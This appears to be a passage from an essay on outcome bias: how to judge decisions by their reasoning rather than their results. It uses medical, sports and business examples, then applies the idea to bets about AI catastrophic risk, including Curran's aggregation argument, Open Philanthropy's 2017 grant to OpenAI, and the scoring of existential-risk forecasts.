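These are large effects. The corresponding estimates from 1988 were 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the designs differed. Their experiment had no group that rated the decision without learning the result, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

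Nearly all the students whom Baron and Hershey questioned said that outcomes shouldn't count, but in the replication only 44 participants said so. The average answer there was well above 4 on a scale where 5 meant that outcomes definitely should count. The 44 still rated successes higher than failures, 1.71 against 0.96, which contradicted their stated view. The other participants were consistent. Some of them may have taken "the outcome" to mean the possible results that the physician had to weigh beforehand. Any who meant the actual result hold a mistaken view of what makes a decision good, which is a different problem from failing to follow a correct one.

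### What basketball coaches do after a narrow loss

People lose nothing by answering a questionnaire carelessly, but professional coaches have strong reasons to judge their own choices well. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied how coaches choose their starting players after a win or a loss. A heavy defeat is evidence that something is wrong with the team. But a team that loses by one point has almost the same record in the five games before and after as a team that wins by one, according to Price in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. If coaches responded only to the information in the score, they would treat the two results almost alike.

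Price reports that in data from over 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. The university's account, BYU News' *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, gives a larger difference, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. It adds that, according to the economists' model, hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

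Coaches also respond to luck. They have almost no influence over how accurately their opponents shoot free throws, and betting markets can't predict it. Yet if the opponents make 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach is about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up. *Replication* (2023) confirms the main result for the NBA and extends it to women's and college basketball and to American football, though the bias has weakened over time in some cases.

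This is good evidence that coaches overreact to losing, but weaker evidence of what they believe. A coach who knows that a one-point loss means little may still change the team to satisfy an owner who thinks otherwise. In 2017 the Phoenix Suns fired their coach three games into the season.

### Resulting and the Super Bowl pass

Poker players call the same mistake *resulting*, which means judging the quality of a decision by its outcome. Annie Duke, a former professional player, learned the word from more experienced players, who warned her against changing her strategy just because a few hands had gone badly. Her main example in *Thinking in Bets* (Duke, 2018) is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl, American football's championship game. With 26 seconds left, the Seattle Seahawks were four points behind the New England Patriots and one yard from a touchdown that would put them ahead. They had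 three attempts left and one timeout to stop the clock. Nearly everyone expected their coach, Pete Carroll, to have Marshawn Lynch, one of the best runners in the league, carry the ball. Carroll called for a pass, the Patriots intercepted it, and Seattle lost. Several newspapers described his decision as the worst call in Super Bowl history.

Duke argues that Carroll made a good decision and was unlucky. She writes that opponents had intercepted none of the 66 passes from the one-yard line that season and about 2% over the previous fifteen seasons. The figure of 66 seems to be a slip, since Grantland's *Super Bowl Wrap-up* counts 108 such passes, of which 66 were touchdowns. The absence of interceptions is also weaker evidence of a low risk than it seems, because at a true rate of 2%, about one season in nine would have none in 108 passes. *There Was a 3.1% Chance of an Interception* (Goldner,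 2015) puts the long-run rate at 3.1%.

On any of these counts an interception was unlikely, so the one that happened doesn't suggest that Carroll had overlooked a large risk. But a low interception rate doesn't show that passing was better than running, because that depends mostly on the clock. Seattle had time for only two runs, while an incomplete pass would stop the clock and leave time for a third play. Princeton CITP's *In Partial Defense of the Seahawks' Play Calling* works through an example in which runs score 85% of the time, and passes score 50% of the time and are intercepted 1% of the time. The second column below repeats the calculation with Goldner's long-run rates, rounded to 54%, 48% and 3%. Both columns ignore sacks and fumbles.

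| Plan | Chance of scoring, Princeton's assumptions | Chance of scoring, Goldner's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Run, run | 97.75% | 78.8% |
| Pass, run, run | 97.90% | 86.6% |
| Run, pass, run | 98.75% | 88.3% |

Passing at some point is better than running twice, which supports Carroll. But running first is better still, because Seattle then risks an interception only if the run fails. The usual reply is that after a failed run, the Patriots would have known a pass was coming. With Goldner's rates, that knowledge would justify passing first if it cut the later pass's success rate from 48% to below about 40%. We can't tell from the interception rate whether the success rate would have fallen that far.

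League averages also don't reflect the strengths and weaknesses of these two teams. Grantland notes that the Patriots were the worst team in the league at stopping short runs and that Seattle was the second best at making them. However, Lynch had scored on only five of his 12 attempts from the one-yard line in three seasons. Grantland concludes that the pass was a bad decision, but not the worst a coach has ever made. Goldner also thinks Seattle should probably have run, and estimates that running would have improved its chances by about 5.6%.

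These critics cite facts that Carroll could have considered before the play, so they aren't resulting. Duke asks her readers to imagine the headlines if Seattle had caught the pass, and she is surely right that the press would have praised him. That is a good reason to distrust the headlines, but it doesn't settle whether he made the right call.

### When a result is evidence

In the Nautilus interview *The Resulting Fallacy Is Ruining Your Decisions* (2017), Duke acknowledges that outcomes can reveal bad decisions if there are enough of them. One car accident is weak evidence of bad driving, but fifteen in a year are strong evidence. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise.

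Suppose a board reviews 100 decisions and half of them are sound. Sound decisions fail 10% of the time and unsound ones 40%.

| | Succeed | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50 sound decisions | 45 | 5 |
| 50 unsound decisions | 30 | 20 |
| Share that are sound | 60% | 20% |

If the board knows only that a decision failed, the chance that it was sound drops from 50% to 20%. If the decision succeeded, the chance rises to 60%. A failure multiplies the odds of soundness by 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, and a success multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or one and a half. So if someone's decisions are either all sound or all unsound, and luck is independent from one to the next, it takes four successes to outweigh one failure. Two failures alone lower the chance of soundness to about 6%.

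The strength of the evidence depends on how much the failure rates of sound and unsound decisions differ. If sound decisions failed 35% of the time instead of 10%, a failure would lower the chance that the decision was sound only from 50% to 47%. A one-point loss in basketball is similarly weak evidence that a decision was unsound.

Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. In the table, a board that investigated every failure but no successes would never examine 30 of the 50 unsound decisions.

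All this assumes that the board doesn't know what the decision-makers knew. Whether a decision was sound depends on the options, the aims and the information available at the time. A judge who knows all of these and can assess them can tell whether the decision was sound without knowing the result. Baron and Hershey tried to put their subjects in this position. But a judge may have the information and be unable to assess it, like a patient looking at his own X-ray, and then the result may still help.

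A result can also inform the next decision without changing how we should judge the last one. If far more than 8% of a hospital's bypass patients die, its physicians should revise that figure and may have to stop recommending the operation, but their earlier recommendations could still have been sound.

### Competence, blame and reward

People who ask whether someone "got it right" may want to know whether the choice was sound, whether the person is competent or to blame, or whether to reward or penalise them. The outcome can matter to only some of these questions.

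Competence includes carrying out a decision as well as making it. If the physician who recommends a bypass also performs it, the patient's death may be evidence of poor surgery even though the recommendation was sound. Baron and Hershey therefore had other staff perform the operation in their fourth experiment.

Blame depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Duke observes that no sober person thinks getting home safely shows that driving drunk was a good decision. The lucky driver took the same risk as one who hits a pedestrian, and on this view deserves as much blame for taking it. Baron and Hershey nevertheless think it can make sense to punish people more for worse consequences, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Since outcomes can matter for punishment, they asked about the quality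 of thinking and avoided the word "responsible", which people might take to be about punishment. The word can also be about credit, since participants in the 2023 replication held decision-makers more responsible for successes than for failures.

Rewards and penalties affect future choices, so setting them takes more than judging whether a past decision was sound. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain $100,000 or lose $150,000, an expected loss of $25,000 for the employer. If the manager gets 10% of any gain and the employer excuses losses as bad luck, the manager can expect to make $5,000 and has a reason to go ahead. If the manager also has to pay 10% of any loss, he or she can expect to lose $2,500. Rewarding successes while excusing failures therefore encourages managers to take bad risks. The employer could try to reward sound reasoning instead, but the manager usually knows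 more about the investment and can make a bad one look reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that people judging a decision may have to rely on its result when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive them.

The objection is that this punishes bad luck. In the example above, a board that dismissed everyone whose decision failed would lose five people who had decided well and 20 who had decided badly, and would keep 30 others who had decided badly. Such a policy would also change how people decide. In a podcast interview, Annie Duke argues that people make defensive choices when they expect others to judge them by short-term results. She thinks that if Lynch had run and failed, the public would have credited the Patriots' defence and not blamed Carroll. A coach who wants to keep his job may therefore choose the conventional play even when he thinks another is better.

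Both arguments seem right, and they affect how to use results rather than whether to use them. A manager who shares in gains and losses over many investments has little reason to make reckless ones, and good and bad luck will partly cancel out. Luck matters far more when an employer dismisses someone after a single failure. Platt, one of the economists who studied the coaches, advises employers to look at how far someone missed a target and to allow for what that person couldn't control. Under a rule agreed in advance, an employer can also make someone bear part of a loss without concluding that they decided badly.

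When the reasoning is available, Duke recommends asking for opinions on a decision before revealing the result. The person asking describes the problem up to the moment of choice, without saying what they chose. If everyone already knows the result, she asks them to imagine the opposite result and explain why it happened. She also suggests dividing a group in two, telling one half that the decision turned out well and the other half that it turned out badly, and then having them compare their assessments.

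## Judging bets about AI risk

The bypass cases came with known probabilities, and people could see afterwards whether the patient had survived. In decisions about catastrophic risks from AI, the probabilities are often guesses, and the worst outcome might leave nobody to judge the decision.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

The philosopher Emma Curran gives an example of such a choice in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022). Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients' lives. Or he can fund AI security research that would protect a country of 100 million people. Everyone there faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in the same AI catastrophe, and his donation would halve that risk.

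| | Treatment | Research |
|---|---|---|
| People who benefit | 10 | 100 million |
| Gain in each person's chance of survival | Almost 100% | 0.00005% |
| Expected number of lives saved | Almost 10 | 50 |
| Chance that the donation saves anybody | Almost 100% | 1 in 2 million |

Anyone who adds up expected lives will fund the research, whether Arthur works person by person or state by state, as with Harsanyi's formula. Curran's argument concerns people who object to this kind of adding up. Suppose a man lies unconscious on a railway line, and stopping the train would make its passengers late. Most people think a bystander must stop the train, however many passengers there are. One reason is that no single person suffers the sum of all the delays. Another is that weighing delays against the man's life seems disrespectful to him.

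Some who share this view never add up different people's claims to help. Others add up only *relevant* claims, meaning those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. They would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death, but would never let delays outweigh a death.

In this debate, the strength of a person's claim on an ex ante view depends on how much an option improves that person's own prospects. On an ex post view, the relevant claim is that of whoever would turn out to be harmed, discounted by how unlikely the harm is. Curran illustrates this with a case from Norman Daniels. Five doses of a medicine can either cure Bernard, who is dying, or vaccinate five people, exactly one of whom will otherwise catch the fatal disease. Bernard's claim is much stronger ex ante, because each of the five has only a one-in-five risk, but the claims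 are equal ex post, because somebody dies either way.

In Arthur's case, the ex ante view clearly favours the patients. Each patient gains almost a whole life, while each of the 100 million gains one chance in two million. To show that such small claims aren't even relevant, Curran imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. Harry must cross, although he runs a tiny risk of being killed. If he may not put that risk ahead of the child's life, she argues, a tiny risk of death isn't relevant to a near-certain death. But the case has only one person on each side, so someone who adds up all claims would also tell Harry to cross. Showing that 100 million such risks would still count for nothing takes a further argument.

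Curran accepts that an ex post view which adds up relevant claims would require Arthur to fund the research if the 100 million people faced independent risks. About 100 of them would die without his donation and about 50 with it, so he could tell the patients that he had let ten people die to save about 50 others. But either everybody or nobody would die from the AI risk, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. In *Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), the published version of her paper, she concludes that each of the 100 million has a claim against death discounted by 99.99995%. Arthur can't tell the patients that others would have died in their place, because he is almost certain that nobody would have.

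Fleurbaey's criterion also gives low priority to hazards that kill either everybody or nobody, but it does so because these hazards leave people equal. Curran's reason is that the donation will almost certainly save no one.

The name "ex post" misleads philosophers too. In the comments on *Summary*, an online digest of Curran's paper, Richard Chappell asks why anyone should have an ex post complaint about a harm that never happens. The reply is that a complaint can't guide a decision if it exists only after the event.

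### Replies to Curran

One objection is that real risks from AI may be far higher than one in a million. Curran answers that the size of the risk matters less than how much a donor can reduce it, and that we can rarely be very confident of changing the far future. She allows some exceptions, such as leaving money in trust. She also accepts that people who face a very large risk might deserve extra priority because they are so badly off.

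Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* reaches a similar verdict on the ex ante view. Contractualism is the theory that an act is wrong if we can't justify it to the people it affects, and AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Rethink Priorities thinks an ex ante contractualist should probably remove Amy's risk, even though this would save half a life on average and removing the other people's risks would save two. But the paper concedes more, accepting that work on AI risk would take priority if the danger to people now alive and the difference a donor could make were both large enough.

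The size of the difference matters a great deal. Rethink Priorities says that people commonly assume efforts against extinction might cut the risk by one in 10,000. That would be worth 200 times as much to each person as Arthur's donation, and with eight billion people alive it would save 800,000 lives on average. A single donation would presumably achieve only a small fraction of this. Someone who pays for bednets also slightly lowers the risk of death for each person in a large group, rather than rescuing ten identified patients, so the contrast is less stark than in Arthur's case.

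Francis (2024), who also rejects unlimited aggregation, gives a more fundamental reply in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Suppose a lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian. Each New Yorker has a one in 10,000 risk of dying and Ted is certain to die, so the ex ante view seems to favour saving Ted. Francis finds this incredible and concludes that the New Yorkers' small risks must be relevant to Ted's claim.

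The next step in the argument is that the relevance of a person's claim shouldn't depend on how many other people have similar claims. So each New Yorker's claim would still be relevant if that person were the only one at risk, or if the risks were linked so that there was a one-in-10,000 chance of all eight million dying. Francis would therefore remove that linked risk, which would kill 800 people on average, rather than save 100 Texans from certain death. The same reasoning favours Arthur's research, by 50 lives to ten.

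A defender of the ex post view can accept the first step and reject the second, because 800 people will certainly die in the lottery and probably nobody will in the other case. Francis gives another example against this view. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of 100 million lottery tickets, and the holder of the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or save another 99 million people from a broken finger each. Since there is a 99% chance that somebody will die, the ex post view implies that we should stop the lottery. But if Bill, one of the ticket holders, were the only one, it would surely be permissible to prevent the broken fingers instead, just as we may drive someone with a broken finger to hospital despite the tiny risk to pedestrians. Bill's risk is the same in both cases. The ex post view therefore makes the strength of his claim depend on who else holds a ticket,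 even though a main reason for refusing to add up people's claims was to respect them as separate persons.

Francis's own theory may have the awkward consequence that we should let one Californian, chosen at random, die to prevent enough migraines in Texas. Francis replies that we already accept such trades. By a rough estimate in the paper, air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year, yet it is far from obvious that we should stop making them.

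A defender of the research could also decide which claims are relevant before discounting them. Claims against death would then always be relevant to each other, and the claims of the 100 million would prevail. Curran answers that this would rule out a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant, however small the chance of a plane falling on that person, because no amount of convenience is relevant to a death. Francis's theory avoids this problem because it lets a small risk of death stay relevant beside a certain death without letting that risk make smaller claims irrelevant.

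The principle of full information, which ruled out Teresa's gamble, doesn't settle Arthur's choice. He would fund the research if he knew that his donation would prevent the catastrophe, and he would save the patients if he knew that it wouldn't. Since he doesn't know which is true, he has to use the probabilities.

Francis's argument seems stronger, at least against the claim that Arthur must ignore the 100 million. Curran doesn't insist on that conclusion. She says that readers may instead take her example as evidence against theories that don't add up claims, and that perhaps no consistent theory can both support saving the man on the railway line and let us work on catastrophic risks. But unlike any real donor, Arthur knows exactly how much his money will reduce the risk. In practice, people disagree about whether a donation reduces the risk at all.

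### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Under the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. The foundation wanted a close relationship with one of the few organisations that might build transformative AI, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It described itself as willing to invest a lot for a small chance of a very large impact.

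Critics have since accused the foundation of helping speed up a dangerous race. Some argue that this was the outcome to expect, because organisations seldom turn down huge profits and power. They say everyone involved should lose their influence over AI safety. Defenders reply that the foundation was buying influence over OpenAI, not paying it to go faster, and that $30 million was a low price for that influence.

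To judge the decision itself, we need to separate arguments people could have made in March 2017 from arguments that rely on later events.

| Argument | Side | Available in March 2017? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong rival to DeepMind makes a race more likely | Against | Yes |
| Organisations seldom give up large profits for safety | Against | Yes |
| Karnofsky had close personal ties to OpenAI's staff | Against | Yes |
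| A board seat gives influence over a leading laboratory | For | Yes |
| ChatGPT set off a commercial race | Against | No |
| The board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, but he returned within days | Against | No |
| OpenAI promised in 2023 to spend a fifth of its computing power on alignment | For | No |

Ben Hoffman had warned about a race by early April 2017, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, so the warning wasn't hindsight. He argued that DeepMind would have time to check its work if it had a comfortable lead, but that a close competitor would give both organisations a reason to rush. He added that publishing OpenAI's research would help less careful groups catch up. Readers objected at the time that Google Brain, Facebook and others were already in the field, and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, had done far more to start a race in Asia.

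The fact that somebody warned of the harm doesn't mean that any competent person would have foreseen it. Hoffman himself thought it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. In that case, he expected OpenAI to do harm mainly by drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from long-term safety research. If we remember only the warning that now looks prophetic, we judge the critics of 2017 as generously as people judge lucky decision-makers.

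Open Philanthropy also publicly disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These ties justify examining the foundation's reasoning more closely, whatever happened afterwards, but they don't show that the reasoning was wrong.

The later events are harder to use in judging the grant. When OpenAI announced its promise about computing power in July 2023, a defender could say that the grant had succeeded. By May 2024 OpenAI had disbanded the team that was to do the work. The 2017 decision was equally good or bad on both dates. Its quality also didn't depend on whether Altman's dismissal lasted, though if he had stayed out, many people would now cite the board seat as proof of the foundation's foresight. We can still learn from his return how little power a board may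 have when staff and investors support the chief executive, and a foundation considering buying another board seat should take that into account.

Open Philanthropy's preference for long shots is a partial defence of its grant to OpenAI. Suppose sound long shots achieve nothing 90% of the time and unsound ones 95% of the time. If a grant initially had a 50% chance of being sound, learning that it achieved nothing would lower that chance only to 49%. But critics say the grant did harm. A good long shot usually fails by wasting the money, so actual harm would be stronger evidence against the decision. Establishing harm would require knowing how OpenAI would have developed with less money and a different board member, and OpenAI had other substantial sources of funds.

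The best criticism of the grant could have been made when Open Philanthropy published its case for it. That case never discusses whether the money might speed up a race, and says general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial in itself. It also predicts that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important. That prediction now looks good, but OpenAI's importance would increase the grant's possible harm as well as its possible benefit. The foundation did say it couldn't communicate its full thinking, so the omission is a flaw in its public argument but may not have been one in its decision.

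### What survival can show about a forecast

Forecasts about AI risk may not be much easier to judge than grants, even though we can wait and see whether they come true. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, another gives it 0.1%, and we start with equal confidence in each. If no catastrophe happens, the first forecaster will have given that outcome an 80% chance and the second 99.9%. By Bayes' rule, our confidence in the first falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.999), or about 44%, and our confidence in the second rises only to about 56%. Even if we could repeat the experiment independently, we would need 14 survivals in a row to be 95% confident in the lower forecast.

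A catastrophe would be much better evidence, raising our confidence in the first forecaster to 99.5%. But nobody could make the calculation if the catastrophe left no survivors, and this biases any record of forecasts. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where a catastrophe counts as 1 and no catastrophe counts as 0. Lower scores are better.

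| Forecast | Score if there is no catastrophe | Score if there is one | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.20 |

The correct forecast has the better average score, but survivors would see only the first column, where the lower forecast always scores better, even when it is far too low. This problem is less serious for disasters that most people would survive, because someone could record them.

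Another approach is to look for earlier events on which the two forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2024 study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds. After long discussions, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

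Near-term forecasts can show who understands the pace of AI progress. But two people can agree on what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether people will keep control of them, so a good record on the first question is only modest evidence of good judgment on the second.

### Betting on a catastrophe

The two forecasters could bet instead of waiting. Nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world, so the pessimist has to receive the money first. The optimist could pay the pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist would pay back $110 on an agreed date if no catastrophe has happened by then. For simplicity, this example leaves out interest and treats their forecasts of 0.1% and 20% as the chances of a catastrophe by that date.

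| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Expected gain by own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | −$10 | +$100 | $12.00 |
| Optimist | +$10 | −$100 | $9.89 |
| Total | $0 | $0 | |

Both forecasters expect to gain, so both accept the bet, and it counts as an improvement under ex ante Pareto. But it only moves money from one to the other. The bet is good for the pessimist only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 9.1%, and for the optimist only if it is below that, so it fails the No-Betting test, as A and B's project did. The forecasters' agreement is spurious and gives an onlooker no reason to think the bet creates any value.
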